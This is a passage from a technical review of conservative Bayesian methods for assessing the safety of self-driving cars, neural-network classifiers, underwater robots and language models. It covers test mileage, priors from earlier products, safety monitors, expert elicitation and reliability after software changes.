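When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators on board. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now carries passengers without a driver and reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet covered about 50 million miles in three months, a distance that would take RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars more than two years.

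The total is almost exactly RAND's minimum of 275 million miles. The reliability claim these miles support depends on the number of deaths. The next table gives the confidence that X is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, as if one unchanged car had driven all the miles.

| Deaths counted in 271.3 million miles | Uniform prior | Worst case, θ = 0.9, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | Worst case, θ = 0.9, floor equal to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
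| 0 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 79% | 0.002% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | practically 0 | 2% |

Which accidents count can matter more than another hundred million miles of driving. Waymo's published comparisons combine deaths and serious injuries and include crashes regardless of fault. The human rate that RAND used also includes every death. If the assessor counts all deaths for the robotaxis too, the count will include crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Even flawless software could not prevent all of those, so a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on the death rate would be far too low, and a target a hundred times better than human drivers might be unattainable. If the assessor counts only deaths that the robotaxi caused, someone has to judge the cause of each one, and the human rate has to be restricted in the same way.

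The comparison with a national average is also rough. Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas, while the RAND rate covers all American roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average.

More importantly, no single version of the car drove all the miles. Developers update their software during testing, and Waymo has expanded into new cities. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant X may still be a reasonable first approximation if a separate, unchanging safety subsystem prevents most of the accidents that the learned software would otherwise cause. Without such an argument, the 99.4% in the table does not apply to any actual version of the car. The current version may have driven only a small part of the total miles.

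At 50 million miles a quarter, an unchanged fleet would need more than six years to reach the 1.56 billion miles that the worst case requires after one death, and more than forty to reach the 8.8 billion that RAND's estimate to within 20% requires. A growing fleet would get there sooner. All Americans together drive 8.8 billion miles in little more than a day, so a technology in general use could cover that distance, but the decision to allow it would come long before then.

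### Injuries, crashes and disengagements

Less serious accidents happen often enough that the prior hardly matters. RAND's minimum for reported injuries is 3.9 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about a week. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers. With that many events, assessors with very different priors would reach nearly the same estimate, although they could still dispute whether the human benchmark is fair.

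An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found that the cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo also reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer crashes and injure fewer people. It is evidence about deaths only if the assessor can argue that deaths fall along with injuries, because a rare fault that causes a few very severe crashes could raise the number of deaths without visibly changing the number of injuries.

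Disengagements, another kind of frequent event, occur during supervised testing when the car hands control to the human on board or the human takes over. California requires companies to report them, and many researchers have studied the trend. The 2019 paper used 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. It applied eight reliability growth models, which extrapolate the improvement as engineers find and fix faults, and corrected each model for its past errors. After the correction, most of the models predicted that the cars had an even chance of driving about 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

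Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but reject them as evidence of safety. Disengagements depend on the human as well as the car, because a nervous supervisor takes over when there is no danger and an inattentive one misses a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, supervisors may trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could become rarer without a matching fall in dangerous situations. Companies that regulators judge by disengagements also have a reason to reduce them in ways that don't improve safety.

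Extrapolation has a second weakness, which would remain even if every disengagement were a genuine near miss. The trend can improve over several years even though some updates make the car worse. If the latest update is one of those, the forecast stays favorable until the new version begins to fail. Zhao and colleagues do think these models could legitimately be used to set the prior confidence θ. That would first require checking that a model's past predictions at very high confidence, such as 99%, were usually right, which researchers have rarely done.

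## Finding evidence for the prior when a component is learned

With a prior confidence θ of 0.9 that a self-driving car meets its developers' target, 69 million miles without a death were enough for 95% confidence that it kills no more often than a human driver. The miles add little to the assessor's confidence. A car that meets the target is only about 2.1 times as likely to complete them without a death as a car at the human rate, so the test raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The assessor needs evidence gathered before the car reaches the road to justify the initial odds of 9 to 1.

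An error in the prior odds carries over in full to the posterior odds. If an assessor uses a θ of 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5, the odds are nine times too high both before and after the test. The car needs 273 million miles to reach 95% from a θ of 0.5.

| θ that the evidence supports | Confidence justified by 69 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
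| 0.1 | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the fraction of similar systems that, after similar verification, turned out to have no safety faults in long operation. The assessor would then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated driving without failures could raise it again, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 36 times RAND's minimum for road tests. If the assessor has a 20% doubt that the simulator reproduces the situations that cause fatal crashes, simulation alone cannot guarantee a θ above 0.8, however many miles it covers.

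### The record of earlier products

For conventional software, the assessor can look for evidence that the system is fault-free, which the staged release of a small fleet relied on believing. Testing the system adds little, because tests cannot distinguish fault-free software from software that almost never fails. In a 2015 paper by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the software is fault-free and gives a 1% chance that its failure probability X is above 0.001. However many tests succeed, the guaranteed confidence that it is fault-free never exceeds 90.9%. It would reach 99.9995% after 10,000 successes if the assessor were certain that X was either zero or above 0.001, but Zhao and colleagues call that certainty unreasonable.

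*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) adds evidence from earlier products of the same development process. Companies have long used such evidence informally, by pointing to similar systems they built that have run for years without trouble. The paper formalizes this reasoning as a three-level model. The development process produces fault-free software some fraction G of the time, each product has its own failure probability, and each demand on a product succeeds or fails. Nobody knows G, so the assessor needs a prior for it.

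In the simplest version, every faulty product has the same known failure probability q. The chance that j products each survive n demands is then

[G + (1 − G)(1 − q)ⁿ]ʲ

Suppose the assessor states only one belief about G, such as 95% confidence that it is at least 0.9. The worst-case prior then puts all its weight at 0.9 or just below. The record is equally likely in both cases, so the assessor learns nothing from it. Adding a second belief lets the assessor learn from the record. In the paper's main example, the assessor is 95% confident that G is at least 0.9 and 90% confident that it is at least 0.99. The table shows how far the 5% doubt about the first belief falls in the worst case.

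| Earlier products, all without failures | Demands on each | Doubt if q = 0.001 | Doubt if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 4.96% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.29% |

If a faulty product fails each demand with probability q = 0.001, it has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 demands. The assessor can therefore be almost certain that all ten products are fault-free, and a hundred times as many demands would add almost nothing. A process that produces a fault-free product with probability G = 0.9 will produce ten in a row 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only 0.5% of the time. The assessor therefore learns much more about the process by testing more products than by testing the same ones for longer. If q is one in a million, 10,000 demands are too few to expose the faulty products, and the assessor needs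 a long record as well as many products.

These beliefs also give a probability that the next product is fault-free. This probability is at least 93.6% before the assessor sees any record. With q = 0.001, it rises to at least 96.5% after ten clean products and at least 98.5% after fifty. Most of this confidence comes from the assessor's initial 90% belief that the process almost always succeeds. The assessor therefore still needs to justify a prior, but for the process that makes the programs rather than for a single program.

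Faulty products do not all have the same q, so the paper replaces it with R, the probability that a product is faulty but still passes its n demands. If the assessor states only one belief about G and one about R, a good record increases their doubt. In one example, the doubt that G is at least 0.9 rises from 5% to 5.7% after ten products without a failure. This happens because the record rules out processes that make unreliable products. Of the remaining processes that the worst-case prior allows, it favours one that makes slightly less than 90% fault-free products and whose faulty products are reliable enough to pass. To get a useful result, the assessor needs two beliefs about G and a firm upper limit on R. If R cannot exceed 0.0095, fifty products without a failure reduce the doubt from 5% to 0.05%.

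This assumes that the earlier products and the new one are independent draws from the same population. Zhao and colleagues find this most convincing for a product line, where one team uses the same tools and checks under similar budgets and deadlines. A company could find more products by including everything built to the same industry standard, but the assumption would be harder to defend because the developers may differ in skill, some may report failures less carefully, and somebody chose which products to count. Zhao and colleagues doubt that fifty comparable products will often be available. The record of one component installed in many plants may be easier to obtain, and it can support confidence that the component will work in another plant of the same kind.

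The similarity assumption is even weaker for machine learning. Two networks from the same team and the same training program may have learned from different data, and retraining can change behaviour that the earlier record covered. A long history of safe products helps only if the assessor can explain why these differences in data or behaviour do not matter.

### A simple monitor around a learned driver

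A car maker can avoid some of this difficulty by adding the kind of simple safety monitor described earlier, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out in 2012 what such a monitor is worth, using a pair of protection systems of which either one can keep the plant safe. If system A fails on a demand with a known probability, and system B is so simple that it may be fault-free, then

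chance that both fail ≤ (failure probability of A) × (probability that B is not fault-free)

The bound multiplies the probability that A fails by the probability that B has a fault, and pessimistically assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does. Multiplying is safe here because B's design determines whether it has a fault, and a difficult demand cannot make a fault-free system faulty. Multiplying two ordinary failure probabilities could understate the risk, because the same difficult demand can make both systems fail. If A is a learned driver that makes a potentially fatal error once in a million miles, and B is a monitor with a 1% probability of having a fault, the combined risk is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, close to the death rate in human driving.

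An assessor does not know either number exactly. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* cites a later result for this case. If the assessor has 5% doubt about the bound on each factor, the doubt about the product of the two bounds is at most 10%, however the two doubts are related.

The argument has several weak points on a public road. A reactor protection system can shut the reactor down, but a monitor that stops a car on a motorway may cause a crash. The monitor must also recognise the danger. If it relies on the learned driver's list of nearby objects, neither system will detect a pedestrian missing from that list. Zhao and colleagues add that retraining the driver changes the set of errors the monitor has to catch.

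The two lines of research also make opposite assumptions about monitors. The fault-free argument requires a monitor so simple that it may never fail. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study of self-driving software treats the monitor as a classifier that chooses between "allow" and "intervene", and assumes the assessor is certain that it sometimes chooses wrongly. Each assumption can be reasonable for some monitors. A laser sensor that stops a mine vehicle before it hits a wall may be fault-free. A monitor that judges whether a planned lane change is safe in city traffic almost certainly is not, so an assessor cannot use the fault-free argument for it.

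### Turning the verification of a neural network into a prior

If the learned component itself has to be reliable, the assessor needs evidence about the network. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to obtain a partial prior from it. They take X to be the probability that the network misclassifies the next input in use, and divide it into three parts:

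- the Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier would make because some inputs are ambiguous, such as an image that two people label differently;
- the approximation error, which arises because the chosen network design may be unable to represent the best classifier;
- the estimation error, which arises because training may not find the best network of that design.

Better design and training can reduce the last two errors, and the paper treats reducing both to zero as equivalent to writing fault-free software. An assessor might then state some confidence that X equals the Bayes error, as an assessor of conventional software might state confidence that X is zero. The paper acknowledges that nobody has quantified how most development activities affect these errors.

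The worked example uses robustness verification, a mathematical check that a network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a chosen one. If all possible inputs lay on a line and were equally likely, engineers could choose some that the network classifies correctly and verify a stretch of the line around each. If the verified stretches covered 99.99% of the line, the network could be wrong only on the other 0.01%, so ε would be 0.0001.

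The verification result may be wrong, either because the checking tool has a bug or because an input near a correctly classified one really belongs to a different class. The assessor's confidence that neither problem has occurred is θ. Setting θ = 0.9 gives the same partial prior as in the protection software examples. About 830 classifications without an error would then support 95% confidence that X is at most 0.001.

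The method is much harder to use on real inputs, which consist of many numbers. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each number contains a tenth of the input space when there is only one number, but only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it when there are 100, and a camera image consists of far more than 100. Engineers cannot cover such a space evenly, so they have to know the operational profile, meaning which inputs occur and how often, and concentrate on those inputs. Doubts about the profile add to the doubt in θ. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops a reliability model for classifiers that combines the operational profile with evidence from robustness verification.

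The framework leaves the value of θ open. The suggested sources for it are expert judgement and statistics on how often verification tools are wrong. This approach is defended on the grounds that every safety argument has to deal with confidence in its claims somehow. That is fair, since an engineer who simply accepts the tool's output has in effect set θ to 1, but it does not make a θ of 0.9 any easier to justify.

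### Underwater robots that revise their plans

Robots that work far from people need reliability estimates during a mission, because nobody may be able to intervene. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) studies an underwater vehicle that turns valves. It describes a mission as a set of states, such as normal, unsafe and failed, with a probability for each move between states. Software then calculates the chance of reaching a catastrophic state.

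The method estimates rare and common events differently. After a catastrophic failure, engineers normally redesign the robot, and the earlier record no longer applies. The usable record therefore never contains a catastrophe, and an ordinary Bayesian estimate from it would be too optimistic. The method uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for these events. For common events, such as a failed attempt at a task, it uses a standard family of priors with a range for each parameter.

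Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, extended the method and simulated a robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them with a water jet. Cleaning can damage a chain or the robot. The partial prior for the damage rate, per unit of cleaning time, was roughly as follows:

- 88% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸;
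- a 10% probability that it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷;
- a 2% probability that it is higher, with no upper limit.

Even after 1,000 units of cleaning without damage, the expected damage rate can still be about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the worst case, some 750 times the 10⁻⁸ in which the assessor has 88% confidence. Almost all of this comes from the 2%. Better evidence for the 10⁻⁸ would therefore hardly change the result, but a justified upper limit on the damage rate could change it greatly.

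Before each attempt to clean a chain, the robot compared its possible plans for the rest of the mission. A plan was acceptable if the chance of catastrophic damage was at most 5% and the battery would last. Among the acceptable plans, the robot chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first. The first attempt failed, which used energy and changed the estimates, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded.

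The simulation shows that a robot can use a partial prior to make decisions as it works. The 88% was an input, so the simulation does not show how an assessor could arrive at that figure. The authors suggest surveying experts with the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds, or looking at how similar projects turned out.

### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

An assessor who uses ranges, as the robot studies do for common events, can see signs that the prior was wrong. Suppose experts expect 10% to 20% of attempts to fail, and give this opinion the weight of 10 to 100 observed attempts. The estimate after testing is a weighted average of the expected and observed failure rates.

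| Result of 40 attempts | Estimated failure probability | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% to 20% | 10 points |
| 6 failures (15%) | 11% to 19% | 7 points |
| 20 failures (50%) | 21% to 44% | 23 points |

The range narrows if the results agree with the experts and widens if they conflict, because the answer then depends heavily on how much weight the experts' opinion deserves. A single prior equivalent to 50 attempts, with an expected failure rate of 15%, would give a rate of 31% after the 20 failures and no sign of the conflict.

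This protection helps little with catastrophic failures. A record of 69 million miles driven without a death does not contradict a θ of 0.9, but it would also be unsurprising if the right value were 0.5.

If the assessor can say only that θ lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the worst case is 0.85, where the guaranteed confidence is lowest. The car then needs 112 million miles instead of 69 million. Experts may find it easier to agree on an interval than on an exact figure, but only the lower end of the interval affects the result.

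*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies sets of priors to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, and weights each type of task by how often a particular user needs it. Suppose a model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 10% of legal ones. A user whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% legal has an 83% chance of ten tasks in a row without a failure. If those proportions are reversed, the chance is 39%.

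The paper's model also lets results from one type of task inform the estimate for a related type, such as coding in a different language. Each prior in the set gives its own posterior, and the assessor reports the whole range. The paper contrasts this with an earlier Bayesian method for language models that used only non-informative priors and so could not include what a user actually knew.

The approach assumes that every task starts in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. It therefore does not cover agents, which use tools and memory over a long series of steps, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. A range of priors also does not necessarily give the worst case in the CBI sense. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* points out that varying the parameters of a chosen family of distributions explores only that family, while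 CBI covers every distribution that fits the stated beliefs.

### Asking experts and testing their answers

Salako and Muhammad give the most detailed advice on setting the prior's numbers for a learned classifier. They derive the target ε from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which engineers divide among its components, and get the confidence θ from experts who have examined the independent test results, the robustness analyses, the quality of the development work and the record of comparable systems.

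One recommended source of evidence is formal expert elicitation, which the US nuclear industry has used for quantities with too little data. An interviewer can describe possible outcomes and ask how surprising each would be, instead of asking directly for a probability. This can reveal inconsistent beliefs. An expert who is 90% confident that a classifier's probability of error per classification is at most 0.0001 should give it at least an 81% chance of completing 1,000 classifications without an error. If the expert would put that chance at only 60%, the 90% is too high.

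The assessor may also need a lower limit on X, since a single error otherwise reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. For a classifier, Salako and Muhammad suggest looking at what the best comparable systems have achieved. They cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors, and later tests on street scenes from 27 cities with similar results. An estimate of the Bayes error can also support a limit. The tasks, sensors and conditions must be similar enough for the comparison to hold. An assessor who is unwilling to rule out lower values should reduce the limit, to zero if necessary, and see how the conclusion changes.

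As with the car, a higher limit shortens the test needed after a failure. In the example with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and a claim that X is at most 0.001, one error raises the number of classifications needed from 830 to about 28,400 if the limit is 10⁻¹⁵. If the evidence supports a limit of 10⁻⁶, about 7,700 are enough.

The same evidence can also undermine the rest of the prior. In an example they describe as illustrative, Salako and Muhammad assume 90% confidence that a classifier makes at most about one error in nine billion classifications. If every leading detector still makes errors on datasets of ordinary size, that is as good a reason to doubt the 90% as it is to believe that the error rate has a positive lower limit.

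When experts still disagree, Salako and Muhammad recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for every value that someone can reasonably defend. If the conclusion stays the same, the exact value does not matter. Suppose the experts' values of θ for the classifier range from 0.5 to 0.95. The lowest value requires 3,270 error-free classifications, and the highest requires none. Running all 3,270 settles the disagreement and may take less time than further discussion. For the car, the same range of values requires up to 273 million miles of driving, which gives the developer a strong incentive to argue about θ instead.

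### Whether the judgement can be removed

None of these methods makes the prior objective. Salako and Muhammad say that elicitation is meant to make judgements open and repeatable and to reduce bias, but that there is no objectively correct prior. A track record comes closer to objective evidence, but someone still has to decide which products count as similar. Robustness verification produces a theorem about the network, but the assessor must judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold on the road.

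The methods do show where two people disagree. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation between a company that wants to operate a plant and its regulator. Both accept the record of fifty earlier products, none of which failed, and both want to know whether the process makes fault-free software at least 90% of the time. The regulator is somewhat more cautious on every figure. The table gives each side's remaining doubt, first with only these small differences and then with one larger disagreement added.

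| Larger disagreement | Company's doubt | Regulator's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Doubt before seeing the record: 5% against 50% | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Highest possible share of faulty products that pass their tests: 0.91% against 9.8% of all products | 0.05% | 11% |

Even a regulator who starts with a 50% doubt ends up fairly confident. But a regulator who starts with a 10% doubt and thinks that nearly a tenth of all products might be faulty and still pass is slightly more doubtful after the fifty successes. The calculation shows both sides that the important question is how often faulty products get through testing. Without it, they would probably have argued about how good the company's engineers are. The company's service records may help to answer the question, because some products that passed their tests will have failed later.

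## A new software version or a new city

The calculations so far assume that the failure probability X stays constant, so they do not apply to a new software version or a new city. IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that this discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a reliable system unreliable.

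Other rules are looser. French railway law requires that a change not reduce safety, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers show that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this idea as a probability. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new system, B, is no more likely to fail than the old system, A. The same mathematics applies when one system moves from place A to place B.

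### The old record as a prior

Suppose the assessor has a full distribution for A's failure probability and is certain that B is no worse than A. Littlewood and colleagues show that using A's distribution as the prior for B can make the assessment of B optimistic, even though this choice looks cautious.

In a small example, A's failure probability is either 0.01 or 0.0001, with equal chance. The new version, B, reduces it to 0.002 in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second, so B is never worse than A. The table gives B's expected failure probability as B passes more tests.

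| Tests of B without a failure | Using A's distribution as the prior | Using B's own distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00505 | 0.00105 |
| 100 | 0.00277 | 0.00096 |
| 250 | 0.00086 | 0.00083 |
| 500 | 0.00017 | 0.00063 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00035 |

Before testing, A's distribution overestimates B's probability of failure by a factor of about five. After 500 successes, it is optimistic and gives only about a quarter of the correct probability. The change made bad software fail less often, which also made it harder to detect. Under A's distribution, bad software fails once in 100 demands and has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests, so an assessor who uses that distribution soon rules out the bad case. But if B is bad, it fails only once in 500 demands and has a 37% chance of passing. The bad case therefore keeps 28% of the posterior weight under B's own distribution and only 0.7% under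 A's.

The value 0.002 is close to the worst possible. If the assessor knows only that B is no worse than A, the least favourable value for the bad case after 500 tests is 0.00265, which gives a mean of 0.00066. The same pattern holds for any distribution of A. In the worst case, B is no better than A where A is good, and where A is bad, B improves only to about 1/n above the worst-case mean. The worst prior for the Sizewell B example placed the expert's doubt in the same way.

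The error grows with the length of the test. In one of the paper's examples, A's failure probability has a smooth distribution with a mean of 0.001. After 1,000 successes, B's expected failure probability is 0.00047 with A's distribution as the prior and 0.00050 in the worst case, a small difference. After 100,000 successes, the two figures are 0.0000089 and 0.0000263, so the worst case is about three times as high.

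### Doubt about the improvement

Assessors are seldom certain that a change did no harm. When φ is below 1, the least favourable prior makes B worse than A exactly when A is excellent. With a similar distribution for A and a φ of 90%, B's worst-case expected failure probability never falls below 0.000105, however many tests B passes. A has only a 10% chance of having a failure probability lower than that.

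An assessor who knows less about A gets a weaker result. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that A's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that B is no worse than A. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so they add up to 11%, and B's expected failure probability before testing is about 0.11. A thousand successes reduce this worst-case value to 0.00104, but no number of successes reduces it below 0.001.

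This limit no longer applies if the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of being fault-free. There is then at least a 40% chance that both A and B are fault-free, and after 10,000 successes, B's worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000037.

### Counting miles in A and miles in B

In these examples, A's record matters only through the assessor's beliefs about A. Zhao and colleagues use both records in one calculation for the self-driving car discussed earlier. The assessor has 90% confidence (θ) that A's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate, and is certain that neither A's nor B's rate is below the floor f of 10⁻¹⁵. Apart from that floor, the assessor's only belief about B is φ. The claim, to be held with 95% confidence, is that B's death rate is at most the human rate p.

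If neither record includes a death, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on three points. The last two columns show how the weights on these points change after 69 million miles in A, the distance needed to establish the claim for A itself.

| Death rate in A | Death rate in B | Prior weight | Weight before and after, φ = 0.99 | Weight before and after, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
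| ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 | 89%, then 93.9% | 70%, then 73.8% |
| just above p | just above p | 1 − θ | 10%, then 5.0% | 10%, then 5.0% |
| f | just above p | 1 − φ | 1%, then 1.1% | 20%, then 21.2% |

Only the first point supports the claim. The second represents the doubt about A, with B no better than A. The third represents the doubt about the change, and combines an almost perfect A with a B slightly worse than the human rate. Miles in A halve the weight of the second point but do not reduce that of the third, because an almost perfect A would certainly have produced such a record. Only miles in B can reduce the third point's weight.

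If φ is 1, the third point disappears, a mile in A counts as much as a mile in B, and B needs no further testing. If φ is 0.99, B has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. If φ is 0.8, it has to drive around 170 million according to the paper, or 177 million by the paper's formula. A 1% doubt about the change therefore adds more than a quarter of the original test mileage, and a 20% doubt adds two and a half times that mileage.

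### When more success in A counts against B

Under these assumptions, a longer record for A helps B only up to a point. The next table applies the formula to other distances.

| Miles in A without a death | Miles needed in B, φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69 million | 79 million | 112 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | none | 19 million | 72 million | 177 million |
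| 1 billion | none | none | 20 million | 167 million |
| 10 billion | none | none | 111 million | 258 million |
| 100 billion | none | 867 million | 1.02 billion | 1.17 billion |

After a billion miles in A, the second point of the prior has almost no weight left. That leaves an A that meets its target, paired with a good B, and an almost perfect A, paired with a bad B. A car that just meets the target averages one fatal accident per 9.2 billion miles. It has about a 90% chance of driving a billion miles without one, but only about one chance in 54,000 of driving 100 billion. An almost perfect A would drive either distance without a fatal accident, so as accident-free miles accumulate, it becomes more probable, and so does the bad B paired with it.

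No robotaxi fleet has driven close to the distances at which this reversal affects claims about deaths. The reversal comes much sooner with more modest targets. For a system with an ε of 0.0001, a bound of 0.001, a θ of 0.9 and a φ of 0.95, A's record gives the most support to the claim for B at about 2,900 demands. After that, every further success in A weakens the claim.

Hardly anyone believes that B must be inadequate if A turns out to be superb, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior that implies it. They agree that experience would not support such a belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They recommend that an assessor who finds the worst-case prior absurd look at the evidence again, since the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports or misstated one. They also warn that the absurd prior may be an extreme case of a plausible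 one, in which case the assessor cannot discard it just because the result is unwelcome.

### When to start afresh

With φ at 0.8, B needs 177 million miles even though A has already driven 69 million. An assessor might prefer to ignore A's record and test B as a new car, which takes only 69 million miles if the assessor has 90% confidence that B meets the target. After A has driven 69 million miles, using its record reduces the miles B needs only if φ is above about 0.95.

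Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They also point out that the comparison is uneven, because the fresh start uses a direct belief about B's death rate, while the two-car calculation uses only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with no direct belief about B cannot make a fresh start, because the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however far B drives.

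The obvious remedy is to state both beliefs, and Salako and colleagues derive formulas for the result. The formulas give these distances for the same car after 69 million miles in A.

| φ | Miles in B, with θ = 0.9 for A only | Miles in B, with θ = 0.9 for A and for B | Miles in B, ignoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 19 million | 11 million | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 72 million | 47 million | 69 million |
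| 0.8 | 177 million | 81 million | 69 million |

With the direct belief about B, A's record saves 22 million miles at 95%, instead of slightly adding to the miles needed. At 80%, the assessor still does better without A's record. At that level, the result is now the same 81 million miles for any φ between 10% and 90%.

Extra favourable evidence can weaken a guarantee, again because the stated beliefs permit a strange pairing. With φ at 0.95, the worst-case prior puts a 5% probability on A having a fatal accident on every mile while B meets its target. The first mile A drives safely rules this out, and guaranteed confidence in B drops from 90% to 89.5%. That confidence then recovers, reaches a maximum of about 94% at roughly half a billion miles in A, and eventually falls towards zero.

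### Improvement whatever the old system is like

Whether these pairings are reasonable depends on why the assessor thinks B is better. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence, which support different statements.

Suppose B replaces A, and the assessor knows that B's development process usually produces better products than A's. If A's long record shows that A turned out unusually well for a product of a mediocre process, an ordinary product of the better process may well be worse than A. Confidence that B is no worse than A should then fall as A's good record grows.

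Suppose that B is A with an independent safety monitor added. B fails dangerously only on demands where A would also have failed, so B is no worse than A, however good A is. The remaining doubt is whether the monitor itself might cause harm, for example through a mistake in its specification.

Moving to an easier environment can support the same conclusion. If a car is ten times as likely to fail on a rainy trip as on a dry one, and it rains on 30% of trips in city A and 10% in city B, the overall failure probability per trip is 3.7 times the dry-trip probability in A and 1.9 times in B. The failure probability in B is therefore about half that in A, whatever the dry-trip probability is. This assumes that neither rainy nor dry trips are more dangerous in B than in A.

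Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this second kind of belief unconditional improvement. The assessor has confidence φ that B is no worse than A, and would keep the same confidence after learning A's exact failure probability. The earlier prior allowed all of the doubt about the change to fall on cases where A is almost perfect, whereas under unconditional improvement the doubt is 1 − φ whatever A's failure probability is.

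They prove that as A's failure-free record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches the value from the earlier single-car formula, with φ in place of θ and n counting only B's tests or miles. Once A's record is long enough, the assessor can start B's assessment with confidence φ, and more success in A no longer reduces confidence in B. If φ already meets the required confidence, B in theory needs no testing before it enters service.

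The gain depends on the assessor's initial confidence in A. If φ is 0.95 and B has no miles, the earlier method guarantees at most 94% when θ is 0.9, 89% when θ is 0.5 and 48% when θ is 0.1, even at the best possible length of A's record. Unconditional improvement raises the limit to 95% in all three cases. A long record can therefore make up for weak initial confidence in A, which helps most with learned software, where a high θ is hard to justify.

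The theorem covers only the limit, so it does not give the number of miles in A needed to come close to it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the complete solution to later work. They concentrate on cases where φ is larger than θ. They find this realistic because an added safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, whereas machine-learned systems often fail more than their developers hoped.

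In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) consider the chance that the changed system will operate for a long period without an accident, rather than bounds on its failure probability. The assessor starts with some confidence that the system is fault-free, as in the staged release of a small fleet. According to Salako and Muhammad, the paper shows that operation before the change can strengthen the claim when there is little evidence from after it.

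### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2026) consider a car that stays in the same city and keeps the same software as winter turns to summer. Dangerous combinations such as rain and darkness make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, and on that basis they set φ to 0.9. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

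With 200 summer scenarios completed without failure, the paper reports a guaranteed confidence of 84.4% if there is no winter record and 89.9% after 1,000 successes in winter. Both figures are too high to be guarantees. The following prior satisfies every stated belief:

- 70% on a failure probability of 0.0001 in both seasons;
- 10% on a value just above 0.001 in both seasons;
- 10% on a car that never fails in winter and has a value just above 0.001 in summer;
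- 10% on a car that always fails in winter and has a value of 0.0001 in summer.

It gives only 82.7% without a winter record and 84.7% with one. In the paper, 1,000 winter successes count as much as about 120 summer ones, and with the corrected figures they count as much as about 160. The practical conclusion changes little, because in both cases the winter record adds some evidence but an old success counts for much less than a new one.

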